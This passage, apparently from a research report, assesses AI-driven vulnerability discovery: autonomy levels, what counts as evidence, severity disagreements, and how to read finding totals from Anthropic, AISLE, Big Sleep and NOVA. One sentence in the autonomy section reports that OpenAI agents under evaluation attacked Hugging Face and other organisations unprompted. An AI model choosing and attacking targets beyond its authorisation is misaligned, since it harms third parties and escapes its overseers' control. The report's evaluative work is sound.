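If no report of a zero-day was public, a model that finds the flaw cannot have read about it in one. The finding does not show how far the model had to go beyond what it had read. Big Sleep's 2024 finding is fairly strong evidence that the model did go beyond it, because the faulty code was probably too recent to be in its training data. However, people helped the model, which weakens the evidence.

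### Levels of autonomy

Lbath and colleagues define a system's autonomy by the work it leaves to people. Their six-level scale follows the car industry's scale for self-driving. The dates are for finding vulnerabilities in real software.

| Level | What the system can do | First shown |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task | – |
| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action | – |
| A2 | Carry out the steps a person specifies | January 2024 |
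| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck | October 2024 |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without human intervention | June or August 2025 |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work across many of them for long periods, recovering from its own failures | July 2026 |

A level counts only if most of the system's results are correct. People may check the results afterwards without lowering the level, since correctness is measured that way. This rule is sensible, but it makes the timing of the check important. The June 2025 date for A4 comes from XBOW, a company that submitted its agent's reports to bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. The programmes judged 72% of 886 closed reports to be genuine, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the 72% reflects the work of both the agent and the staff. Without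 this case, A4 would date from August, when a system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported.

The A5 date refers to the agents that OpenAI was evaluating when they attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets.

Assigning a level takes judgement. Lbath and colleagues had AI agents collect and score the evidence, and two of the authors then reviewed the result. The two agreed on the level in 88% of the cases both rated. The scale describes what a system has been shown to do, so applying it to a single finding is only an approximation.

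Big Sleep's 2024 search fits A3. People selected the changes to SQLite, removed trivial ones, adapted the prompt and supplied a test version of the program that stopped when an internal check failed. The agent then decided what to read and which queries to try. When one test failed because the program lacked a component, the agent looked for another component and rewrote the test. Google has said too little about how the 2025 flaw was found to assign a level. People noticed the planned attack and provided the clues, but Big Sleep may have done anything from a few prescribed steps to most of the search.

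**FreeBSD.** Carlini and colleagues write that nobody took part in finding or exploiting the flaw after the initial request. Before that, people had chosen FreeBSD, built the scaffold, and asked for exploits so that they could report the most serious findings first. This fits A4, which allows people to choose the target. In an email to FreeBSD that Anthropic later published, Carlini wrote that he had used a language model to find the flaw, but had validated it himself and reproduced the attack on a fresh machine. An outside company also got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but only with human guidance, so one cannot tell from a working exploit alone how autonomous the model was.

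**AISLE.** Fort writes that AISLE's system handles everything from scanning to testing its own fixes. People choose the targets and, as "high-level pilots", oversee and improve the system, but they do not search for flaws. For prominent projects such as OpenSSL, they also review the fixes and reports, though Fort says this review rarely changes anything. Fort's description leaves unclear whether the pilots only improve the system between searches, which would make this A4, or also step in when a search gets stuck, which would make it A3.

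A commenter on Fort's post raised a different doubt, that in academic work designers often seem to know roughly what a tool will find and build it accordingly. The autonomy scale does not capture this, because it measures what people do during the task and not the knowledge they put into the scaffold beforehand. A system given a detailed list of common OpenSSL mistakes would still reach A4 if it ran alone.

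### What a published account has to include

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge whether a finding is new and whether it is the model's own. The table shows how fully the finders provided each one in their accounts of the four cases.

| | Big Sleep, 2024 | Big Sleep, 2025 | Anthropic, FreeBSD | AISLE, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code version | Latest development version | Not stated | Affected and tested versions | Not stated |
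| Model | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not stated | Mythos Preview | Not stated |
| Scaffold | Main tools shown in use | Not stated | Described in steps | Only the stages |
| Prompts | Contents described | Not stated | Paraphrased | Not stated |
| Hints | A specific earlier change | Secret clues about an attack | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Human steps | Selecting changes, adapting the prompt, preparing the program | Providing the clues, otherwise unclear | Choosing the target, making the request, checking the result | Choosing targets, overseeing, reviewing |

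With the exact code version, readers can check whether a fix already existed on another branch or in a related project. With the model's name, they can also look up when its training data ends and whether a relevant fix was public by then. They need both to assess whether the model could have learned of the flaw from its training data.

The scaffold, prompts and hints show how much of the search was left to the model. The choice of files can make a large difference. In Heelan's test, o3 found the known flaw much less often when it received more code, so a prompt that names the right file or type of error can account for much of a success. The list of human steps should include any selection before the report went out, or readers could mistake the staff's judgement for the model's.

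AISLE's account is the weakest of the three that describe a search in any detail, although its findings are among the best confirmed. OpenSSL accepted all twelve flaws, which shows that they are real and were new to its maintainers, but not how AISLE found them. AISLE sells its system, so it has an understandable reason to keep the details private, but without them readers have only the company's word for its claims about autonomy.

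### What a credit line establishes

Many readers see only the credit line in an advisory. Three accounts of the FreeBSD flaw credit the finder differently. In the record of the fix, markj names Nicholas Carlini as the reporter and does not mention AI. FreeBSD's advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Anthropic credits Claude with the discovery and its own security team with the triage. These statements are compatible, but depending on which one a reader saw, they could conclude that a person found the flaw, that a person found it using a tool, or that the model found it alone. None of the three names the version of Claude.

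OpenSSL credits AISLE's employees by name, but Fort explains that AISLE's system generated the fixes OpenSSL attributes to them. In some reward programmes, AISLE has reported flaws under the pseudonym Giant Anteater. The name in a credit therefore doesn't show whether a person or a model did the work. Even when the credit included an AI company's name, Fort could only guess that Gaynor had used Mythos Preview.

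A credit line shows that the maintainers accepted the report and whom they regard as its source. If it names several finders, it also shows that more than one party reported the flaw. But maintainers do not see how the flaw was found, so any mention of a tool depends on what the finder told them.

Most CVE records do not mention a tool. Lbath and colleagues found that records naming an AI system as finder made up 2.4 to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026, and they treat this as a lower bound. Only 43% of the year's records named any finder. They recommend that records name the tool that found the flaw. This would make AI findings easier to count but would not show how much help the tool had.

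## What proves that a flaw is real and serious

No matter who or what found a flaw, maintainers need to know whether it is real and how urgently they have to fix it. These questions need different evidence. For example, a crash can prove that a memory error exists without showing whether an attacker could exploit it.

### From the model's word to a merged fix

The table ranks seven kinds of evidence by how well they show that a flaw is real, starting with the weakest.

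| Evidence | Error it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | None | The model may have misread the code or made up the problem |
| Agreement by a second model | Slips that a fresh reading catches | Both models may share a false assumption |
| A sanitizer crash | An imaginary memory error | The test program may have caused the crash, or attackers may be unable to reach the code |
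| A proof of concept in a realistic setup | A crash that only a test program can cause | The setup may be rare and the harm small |
| Reproduction by outsiders | A mistake in the finder's own tests | The outsiders may not know what the project promises |
| Acceptance by the maintainer | A misunderstanding of the project's design | The maintainer may have checked in a hurry |
| A merged fix | A polite reply with no consequences | The change may fix a harmless bug, or fail to remove the flaw |

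A second model that checks a finding reads the same code as the first and has often had much the same training. In the scaffold Carlini and colleagues describe, the reviewer is another copy of Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview scanned curl, it reread the source before labelling five findings as confirmed, and curl's developers accepted one of them.

A sanitizer is much less likely to raise a false alarm, because it reacts only to invalid memory accesses that actually happen. But the test program may be at fault, as it was in Google's Snappy example. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a crash in one of FFmpeg's audio decoders but doesn't give its cause or its location in the source code. Three separate fuzzing runs reproduced the crash, which rules out chance but not a mistake in the fuzz target they shared, so someone still had to trace the cause.

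Even a genuine error in the library may be out of an attacker's reach. OpenSSL does not count a crash as a vulnerability if it happens only when a program misuses a function by passing it untrusted data the function was never meant to handle. OpenSSL did accept CVE-2026-7383 as a vulnerability, but rated it Low. In this case, a function that converts text calculated how much memory it needed as a 32-bit number. With 2³⁰ characters of four bytes each, the result was 2³², which wrapped round to 0, so the function reserved a single byte and wrote several gigabytes past it. According to OpenSSL, no certificate or network protocol in the library can trigger this. A program would have to call the function itself with at least about half a gigabyte of an attacker's data, which is why the rating was Low.

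A sanitizer can also stop a program that would otherwise keep running. In CVE-2026-9076, OpenSSL read a few bytes past the end of a buffer while decrypting a message. With a sanitizer, the program crashes every time this happens. In normal use, it crashes only if the buffer lies right at the edge of the program's usable memory. The attacker never sees the extra bytes.

A proof of concept in a realistic setup removes much of this doubt. For CVE-2026-45447, the flaw in which OpenSSL freed an object belonging to the calling program, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl* includes a proof of concept that crashes OpenSSL's own tool for checking signed emails. The tool calls the library as the documentation describes, so other programs probably do too.

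Logic flaws do not always cause a crash. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* reports that wolfSSL reused IVs with the ARIA-GCM cipher, and *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7 · wolfssl/wolfssl* reports that a decryption function did not check the authentication tag. The model found both flaws by reading the code, and neither report included an input that triggers the flaw. Both flaws have CVE records. An expert has to judge reports like these unless someone writes a forgery test suited to cryptographic code.

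Maintainers know best what their software is supposed to guarantee, but a reply from them doesn't mean they accept the report. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "acknowledged by maintainer" means only that they responded. A merged fix is better evidence because somebody was willing to change the code, but it doesn't prove that the flaw was a vulnerability, since maintainers fix ordinary bugs too. It also doesn't prove that the report led to the fix. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reports that several entries on Anthropic's list had patches older than the report. The fix may also be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

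### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of checked findings that prove to be real vulnerabilities:

precision = real vulnerabilities ÷ (real vulnerabilities + false alarms)

Recall is the share of existing vulnerabilities that the search found:

recall = vulnerabilities found ÷ (vulnerabilities found + vulnerabilities missed)

Checking every finding gives a tool's precision, but nobody can calculate its recall on real software because nobody knows how many flaws it missed. The systems in DARPA's competition found 54 of 63 planted flaws, a recall of 86%, but that figure covers only the planted ones. A tool can also raise its precision at the expense of recall by reporting only the findings it can prove, and the real flaws it discards don't appear in any statistic.

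Published precision figures come from very different judges:

| Findings | Judged by | Real |
|---|---|---|
| 112 Firefox reports from Opus 4.6 | Presumably Mozilla, which develops Firefox | 100% |
| 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, up to May 2026 | Six security firms working for Anthropic, and Anthropic itself in a few cases | 90.6% |
| 6,376 findings of any severity from Claude models, up to November 2026 | The same number of outside firms | 94.2% |
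| Reports to wolfSSL | Probably wolfSSL's maintainers | 97% |
| Reports to curl in 2025 | curl's maintainers | about 5% |

The Firefox result is perfect largely because sanitizers had already removed imaginary errors, according to Carlini and colleagues. We can infer little from it about findings that no tool can check automatically. The May figure comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the last two are from Lbath and colleagues, who present them together without saying how many reports each covers. wolfSSL (2026) attributes the steep rise in its CVE numbers that spring to AI, so AI findings probably make up much of its 97%. The curl figure mostly reflects what people chose to send, including reports that nobody had tested.

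"Real" also has more than one meaning. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug exists, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it falls outside their threat model. That is a reasonable way to measure whether the model reports bugs that don't exist, but it overstates how many findings are useful. curl's developers accepted only 11% of the November findings as vulnerabilities, but 91% pointed to a real problem, so the true-positive rate under Anthropic's definition would probably have been close to 91%.

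### Why 89% and 62% can both be true

A flaw's severity is harder to check than its existence. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 reports and chosen exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of them, and a severity within one level in 98%. In May, Anthropic reported that the model had rated all 1,752 findings in the table as high or critical, but reviewers had confirmed only 62.4% of them as high or critical.

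Part of the gap comes from the denominator. The 62.4% is a share of all 1,752 findings, including 165 that weren't real. Reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,587 real findings as high or critical, which is 69%. The rest of the gap is harder to explain, because the May test was easier to pass. If the model rated a flaw critical and the reviewer rated it high, that counted as a mismatch in April but a confirmation in May. Applied to the same findings, the May test should have produced the higher figure.

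Anthropic's dashboard for November offers a likely explanation. It compares the ratings for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

In the November comparison, Claude's severity ratings exactly matched the firms' for 88.0% of findings, almost the same share as in April. Claude rated 1,430 of these findings high or critical. The firms also rated 1,373 of them (96%) high or critical, and rated the other 57 lower. But by May, reviewers had already seen 493 real findings that they did not confirm as high or critical. More than 400 of those must be missing from the November comparison, unless the firms later raised their ratings.

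They are probably missing because the comparison covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of what it has reported to maintainers or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes findings rated critical or high. If a firm lowers a finding's rating, the finding is less likely to reach the list, and if it doesn't, the comparison leaves out the disagreement. Some findings may also have dropped out as duplicates.

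It is less clear what happened in April. The 198 reports may have gone through a similar selection, or they may have been easier to rate because the search then concentrated on memory errors. The reviewers may also have differed. The 62.4% is a better guide for someone who has just received a new finding that the model rates high or critical, while the 88% and 89% better indicate how well the ratings hold up among findings already triaged, at least for November.

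Agreement was lower for critical ratings than it was overall. The firms confirmed only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%, although they rated most of the others high. Across the whole table, Claude's rating was higher than the firm's in 169 cases and lower in 56. Anthropic says this is because the firms consider each project's own severity rules, which the model cannot see. Garrity objects that the ledger gives up to three ratings for a finding but none of the CVSS factors behind them, such as how difficult an attack is. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether the raters disagreed about the flaw or just used different methods.

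A reproducible crash is evidence that a flaw exists, but not that the flaw is critical. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, a 336-byte video file made FFmpeg read one byte before the start of a buffer and crash in all three test runs. Claude rated the flaw critical, while the outside firm rated it medium.

### FFmpeg: certainly real, probably not dangerous

The evidence for the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's video decoder is very strong, and the code shows its cause. The table of slice numbers has 16 bits per entry, and the code marks empty entries by setting every bit to 1, which gives 65,535. The slice counter has 32 bits, so it can reach the same value, and the entry for slice 65,535 then looks the same as an empty one. This matters when the decoder smooths the edges between neighbouring blocks of the picture, which it does only within a slice.

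The marker dates from 2003, when FFmpeg first supported the video format, but Carlini and colleagues say that it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem, and that FFmpeg publicly thanked Anthropic for its patches. According to the blogger tosanjay, several other teams found the flaw again with their own tools after the details came out. Their results confirm that the flaw is real, but are weaker evidence of the tools' ability to find flaws, because the teams already knew what to look for.

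None of this makes the flaw severe. An attacker can write only a few bytes outside the intended memory, and Carlini and colleagues do not rate the flaw critical. They expect a working exploit to be difficult, but their assessment is a prediction. Someone might find a better way to use those few bytes, and testing cannot rule that out. FFmpeg's enormous number of users is a good reason to fix the flaw promptly, but it doesn't change what an attacker can do to any one of them.

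### CVE-2026-45447: high or critical?

Anthropic's list of published findings labels the OpenSSL flaw CVE-2026-45447 critical. Anthropic's detailed page on the flaw gives three ratings: high from Claude, high from the security firm Calif and critical from the maintainer. But OpenSSL's advisory rates it high.

OpenSSL's rating fits its published definitions. A Critical flaw must affect common configurations and be likely to be exploitable. This one affects only programs that check signed messages with OpenSSL's PKCS#7 functions rather than the newer CMS functions. It usually makes the program release the same object twice. Whether an attacker can use that to take control of the program depends on how the program manages memory and what else it does with the object. But Anthropic points out that an ordinary signed email can trigger the flaw, so the problem is more than theoretical.

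According to ITPro's *OpenSSL 3.0 vulnerability*, OpenSSL first rated CVE-2022-3602 critical in 2022, then lowered the rating to high on the day of release because it no longer thought an attacker was likely to be able to run code in common situations.

The "critical" on Anthropic's page probably comes from a CVSS score. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-45447* (2026) shows that someone added a score of 9.8, which is critical, within hours of publication on 9 June. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45447* lists 8.1, which is high, both as its own score and as that of the public CVE database, so the 9.8 apparently didn't last. The two scores differ in one answer, whether an attack is easy or complex:

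| Attack complexity | Impact part | Ease-of-attack part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.9 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| High | 5.9 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

High complexity is the more convincing answer because so much depends on the program under attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA seems to have reconsidered along similar lines. On 9 June it judged that attackers could automate the attack, but in its 10 June assessment, included in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45447 (GCVE-0-2026-45447)* (2026), it judged that they could not.

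OpenSSL warns that other people's CVSS scores may differ greatly from its own ratings. According to Anthropic's glossary, a maintainer's rating typically comes from a published advisory, and OpenSSL's advisory has rated the flaw High from the start. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* also commits the company to generally defer to maintainers when the two disagree about severity. The label is therefore most likely a data-collection mistake rather than an attempt to exaggerate, particularly as Anthropic's own model rated the flaw high. The page also dates the report to OpenSSL to 28 May, while OpenSSL dates it to 27 April. The maintainers' advisory is the better source for both the severity and the date.

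### Should maintainers demand a working exploit?

An exploit can settle whether a flaw is real and serious when reading the code can't. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the FreeBSD overflow if Mythos Preview had not produced a working attack. The model also wrote an exploit for wolfSSL's certificate flaw, whose official description mentions only "reduced security".

Requiring proof might also reduce the number of worthless reports, because a finder can't produce a working attack on an imaginary flaw. Lbath and colleagues found two reward programmes that require proof with every report, but nobody has measured whether this helped. The proof can be much less than an exploit, such as an input that crashes the program.

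Requiring a full exploit is a problem because a failed attempt proves very little. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times and got partway to controlling the program in another 29 attempts. The flaws were the same, so anyone who had judged them by the first experiment would have badly underestimated them.

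Such a rule would also hold back reports of serious flaws. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, the separate computers that cloud providers rent out on shared hardware. A malicious customer could write outside the program's intended memory on the host machine and easily crash it, which would be serious enough for a cloud provider. The model could not build a working exploit that did more. Waiting until it could would have left the provider exposed for longer and helped only attackers.

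An exploit is also dangerous. The finder, the firm that checks it and the maintainers may all hold copies, and a leak would give a ready-made attack to people who could not have written one. The danger is greatest before a fix exists, when the maintainers want the evidence. After the fix is released, keeping the exploit secret protects users less, because models in demonstrations have built exploits from public fixes within hours. Many machines will still be vulnerable at that point because they do not yet have the update.

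It makes more sense to ask for a proof of concept wherever one is possible, and for an exploit only when the result would change what the maintainers do. At OpenSSL, a dispute over whether a flaw is Moderate or High could justify an exploit, because the fix for a Moderate flaw generally has to wait for the next scheduled release. A dispute between High and Critical, as with CVE-2026-45447, rarely would, because OpenSSL advises users to install either kind of fix as soon as possible. If the flaw allows forged signatures, the proof of concept is already an exploit, and the finder has to protect it as one.

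## What the number of findings does and does not show

By 2 November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 629, according to Anthropic. Neither number measures how good the models are at finding flaws, because the first includes false alarms and duplicates, and the second depends mainly on how fast people check, report and fix the findings.

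### From candidates to fixes

The figures come from a dashboard that covers one year of findings:

| Stage | Findings | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every crash or suspected vulnerability from a Claude model, before any triage |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside security firm has checked |
| Valid | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firm confirmed as real bugs |
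| Reported after review | 1,862 | Findings that maintainers received after a firm had confirmed them |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings that Anthropic sent without this check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reports followed by a released fix, as far as Anthropic knows |

The table does not follow a single group of findings from stage to stage. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 valid findings, or 31%, had reached maintainers after passing a firm's review. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports in total, but the other 3,225 had skipped that review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The total therefore can't be read as 85% of the valid findings, and the firms' high confirmation rate is little evidence about most of the reports.

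Up to 4,147 valid findings had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic attributes this to limited capacity, but some of these findings are probably bugs that someone else had already reported, which Anthropic also counts as valid. About 28,400 other candidates, three quarters of the total, had not been reviewed by a firm or sent to a maintainer.

Counting these unchecked candidates can produce misleading percentages. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) divides 202 fixed flaws by 26,153 candidates to get 0.8%, which treats every unchecked finding as if it had failed a check. Dividing by the number of reports is fairer. As of November, maintainers had fixed 12% of those, though some were too recent for anyone to have fixed.

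Garrity's criticism of the figures themselves is stronger. After an update in August, the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but Anthropic's list of individual findings showed only 202. He also doubts the confirmation rate, because the list contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But a withdrawn entry is not necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws entries when the bug was already known or when it edits the description and creates a new entry.

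Duplicates can inflate the totals, however. Three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, mainly because Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. Since nobody has triaged most of the 37,966 candidates, they probably include many more duplicates.

Findings also don't correspond one-to-one with CVE records. A FreeBSD finding that combined two errors received two records, while three findings in the remote desktop program FreeRDP share the same advisories. Anthropic's count of 733 identifiers exceeds the number of patched findings because a finding can have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory, and some findings receive an identifier before a fix exists.

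By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings, of which maintainers had patched 97. By November, the number of candidates had grown by about 65%, while the number of reports had tripled and the number of patches was six and a half times as high. Most of the growth in patches therefore came from people working through findings rather than from models producing more of them.

### The projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

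In May, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code, even if it found nothing more. The model had given these ratings to 6,202 findings. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as both real and high or critical:

1,094 ÷ 1,752 = 62.4%

62.4% of 6,202 ≈ 3,870

Only 1,094 of these flaws were confirmed. The other 2,780 or so were a prediction that assumed the 4,450 unreviewed findings resembled the 1,752 reviewed ones. If Anthropic had picked the 1,752 at random, the margin of error would be only about 120 flaws. But Anthropic prioritises findings that look severe, and it did not explain how it had selected these. If the reviewers started with the clearest and most serious cases, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. If 30% of the rest were confirmed, for example, the total would be about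 2,400.

Later figures support part of the assumption. By November, the firms had reviewed more than three times as many findings, and the share of real bugs had risen from 90.6% to 94.2%. The two groups differ because the later one includes less severe findings and findings from other Claude models, but there is no sign that the model's real findings were running out. Nothing published since May tests the assumption about severity. The November comparison covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure list, which probably leaves out many that the firms downgraded.

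The projection may also be too high because it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and because it relies on the firms' severity ratings, which can be higher than the maintainers'. Among findings Garrity looked at that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. If 90.6% of the 6,202 findings are real, as among the reviewed ones, there are about 5,620 real flaws. Applying the 56% limit leaves about 3,150 that maintainers might also rate high or critical. This figure is rough because maintainers have rated only a small and probably unusual selection of the findings.

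The projection is too low in one respect, because it omits 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, and reviewers sometimes raise such ratings. In the November comparison, they raised 38 of 438 to high or critical. That share is probably inflated, since a finding is more likely to reach the list if a firm considers it serious, but even 2% of 16,817 would add more than 300 flaws. The evidence supports "probably a few thousand" serious flaws better than "nearly 3,900".

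### Claims that outsiders can and cannot check

The security company Palo Alto Networks published a much larger claim in August 2026. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that the company's system, NOVA, found 14,090 "confirmed vulnerabilities" in 3,915 open-source projects within two months. Several models search the code. Other agents then write a proof of concept for each candidate and run it in a clean environment, and people do only the final review.

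This is a sensible method, but outsiders can't check the result. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that the company named no affected project, published no CVE identifier and did not say when it had reported any of the flaws. The company had a good reason not to describe unfixed flaws, but it could have stated, without helping attackers, how many reports it had sent and how many the maintainers had accepted. It also sells a product that blocks attacks on unpatched software, so it benefits commercially from a large number of findings.

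Zou describes 99.4% of the flaws as previously unreported because only 85 matched a public record. The lack of a match isn't evidence that the other 14,005 are real, since a false alarm wouldn't match either. It also doesn't show that they were new to the maintainers, who may have received private reports. Most of the 85 matching records appeared two to eight weeks after NOVA's discovery, which suggests that other people are finding some of the same flaws.

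The average of 3.6 findings per project is also misleading:

| Type of project | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and JavaScript/TypeScript | 3,833 | 6,117 | 1.6 |
| PHP, C/C++, Java and others | 82 | 7,973 | 97 |

Over half of the findings come from 82 projects, many of them large applications. Some findings may result from the same error. Zou lists 1,280 flaws in packages that other software uses, and 4,141 cases where an application could reach a flawed package. If the total of 14,090 includes these cases, it contains at most 9,949 separate errors. The share of findings rated high or critical depends on the scoring method. It is 28.6% under CVSS 3.1 and 39.7% under CVSS 4.0. The article's summary gives the higher figure, rounded to 40%.

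TitanCA, the system from Singapore that checks code as developers change it, has a far smaller total that is much easier to verify. Zhang and colleagues count only the 203 flaws that developers confirmed and fixed, and they list the 118 that have CVE records, so anyone can look up the affected project and the fix. NOVA may well have found many more real flaws, but the published evidence for TitanCA's 118 is stronger than for any of NOVA's 14,090.

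Outsiders can check only some of the findings Anthropic reports. It publishes its rejected findings as well as its successes, and names the affected projects once a flaw no longer has to stay secret. But in May, Anthropic announced that the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. For most of these, outsiders have to rely on the partners' own reports.

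### What a claim about ability has to state

A large total can come from a capable model, a large budget or code that nobody has examined before. To tell these apart, a reader needs the following figures:

- **Projects searched.** This includes projects where the search found nothing, and how the searchers chose them. Ten flaws in ten projects mean something different from ten flaws in ten thousand.
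- **Number of runs.** Anthropic's OpenBSD search took about a thousand, so a model that found the same flaw in ten would be far more efficient.
- **Total cost.** Computing is only part of it, because people also have to build the system and check its findings.
- **Failures.** The number of rejected and unchecked findings shows how much work the accepted ones required. A test on code with known flaws can also show how many the search misses.
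- **What counts as one finding.** The total should exclude duplicates and give a date, since later checks can reduce it.
- **Results of other methods on the same code.** Fuzzers, human experts and other models should get a comparable budget. In DARPA's competition, for example, ordinary fuzzers alone found more than half of the planted flaws.

None of the three accounts gives all of this. Zou gives the number of projects but not the number of runs, the cost or the number of rejected candidates. Zhang and colleagues give the number of repositories but not how many of TitanCA's reports developers rejected. Anthropic reports that the firms rejected 367 findings and that 680 projects received reports, but its dashboard does not show how many projects Anthropic searched or at what cost.

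Comparisons on the same code are particularly rare. Zou compares NOVA with OSS-Fuzz, which had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by August 2023. However, the OSS-Fuzz figure counts fixed vulnerabilities, while NOVA's total includes all findings, fixed or not. Zou also does not describe running fuzzers on the projects NOVA examined.

NOVA's developers compared several models on 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that the others missed. Zou concludes that a search needs several models. That may be right, but the same model also finds different flaws each time it runs. To separate the two effects, the team would have to compare several models with repeated runs of one model at the same cost.

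### Was Mythos Preview better at finding flaws?

It is also hard to separate ability from effort when judging the best-known claim, that Mythos Preview was a leap forward. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, reached a different conclusion about finding flaws than about exploiting them.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests.

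There was no similarly good test for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at the CVE records of 21 large organisations. In May 2026, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws in those records was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing had given companies up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Epoch AI therefore considers Mythos Preview's improvement at finding flaws unclear, and thinks its advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

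Repeated runs often find more vulnerabilities, so a single scan of curl is not enough to support Epoch AI's further inference that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything there that Mythos Preview could have found.

Anthropic's own test on about 7,000 entry points provides better evidence of an improvement. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as either older model. Each model had one run per entry point, so a larger search can't explain the difference. But the test does not hold cost constant, and counting crashes misses most logic flaws.

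### Small models with the right passage

Fort of AISLE, which competes with Anthropic in this field, tested whether cheaper models could recognise the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Fort gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function and told them it handled data from the network. All eight found the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on an arithmetic overflow.

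After a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code, Fort tested six models three times on both versions:

| Model | Found the flaw in the faulty code | Recognised the corrected code as safe | Result on OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Full explanation |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Called the code secure |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Missed |
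| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Partial explanation |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Dismissed the overflow |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Missed |

The perfect scores on the faulty code show little on their own, because a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score just as well. The models raised a false alarm about the corrected version in 12 of 18 attempts. Ordinary safe code may be easier to judge than code that looks almost exactly like a known flaw, but even a much lower error rate would produce thousands of false alarms across an operating system.

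Giving a model the right function removes most of the search. The model doesn't have to choose that function from thousands, find out that an attacker controls the data, or reject all the other functions that look suspicious. Being asked about one function also hints that something may be wrong with it. Fort acknowledges that these were not searches of a whole codebase. The results do show that recognising an overflow, once someone has isolated it, no longer requires an expensive model.

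AISLE's later scanner gives small models no such hints. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar tried to reproduce the scanner's detection of the FreeBSD flaw with two freely available models on about 50 files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that result. Even this test was easier than a full search, because the files came from the part of the system known to contain the flaw.

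### What the CVE records show

CVE records are public and cover all kinds of software, so they avoid some of the problems of finders' own totals. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The number of records crediting an AI system with the discovery rose from 268 to 2,290, which accounts for only about 4% of the overall increase.

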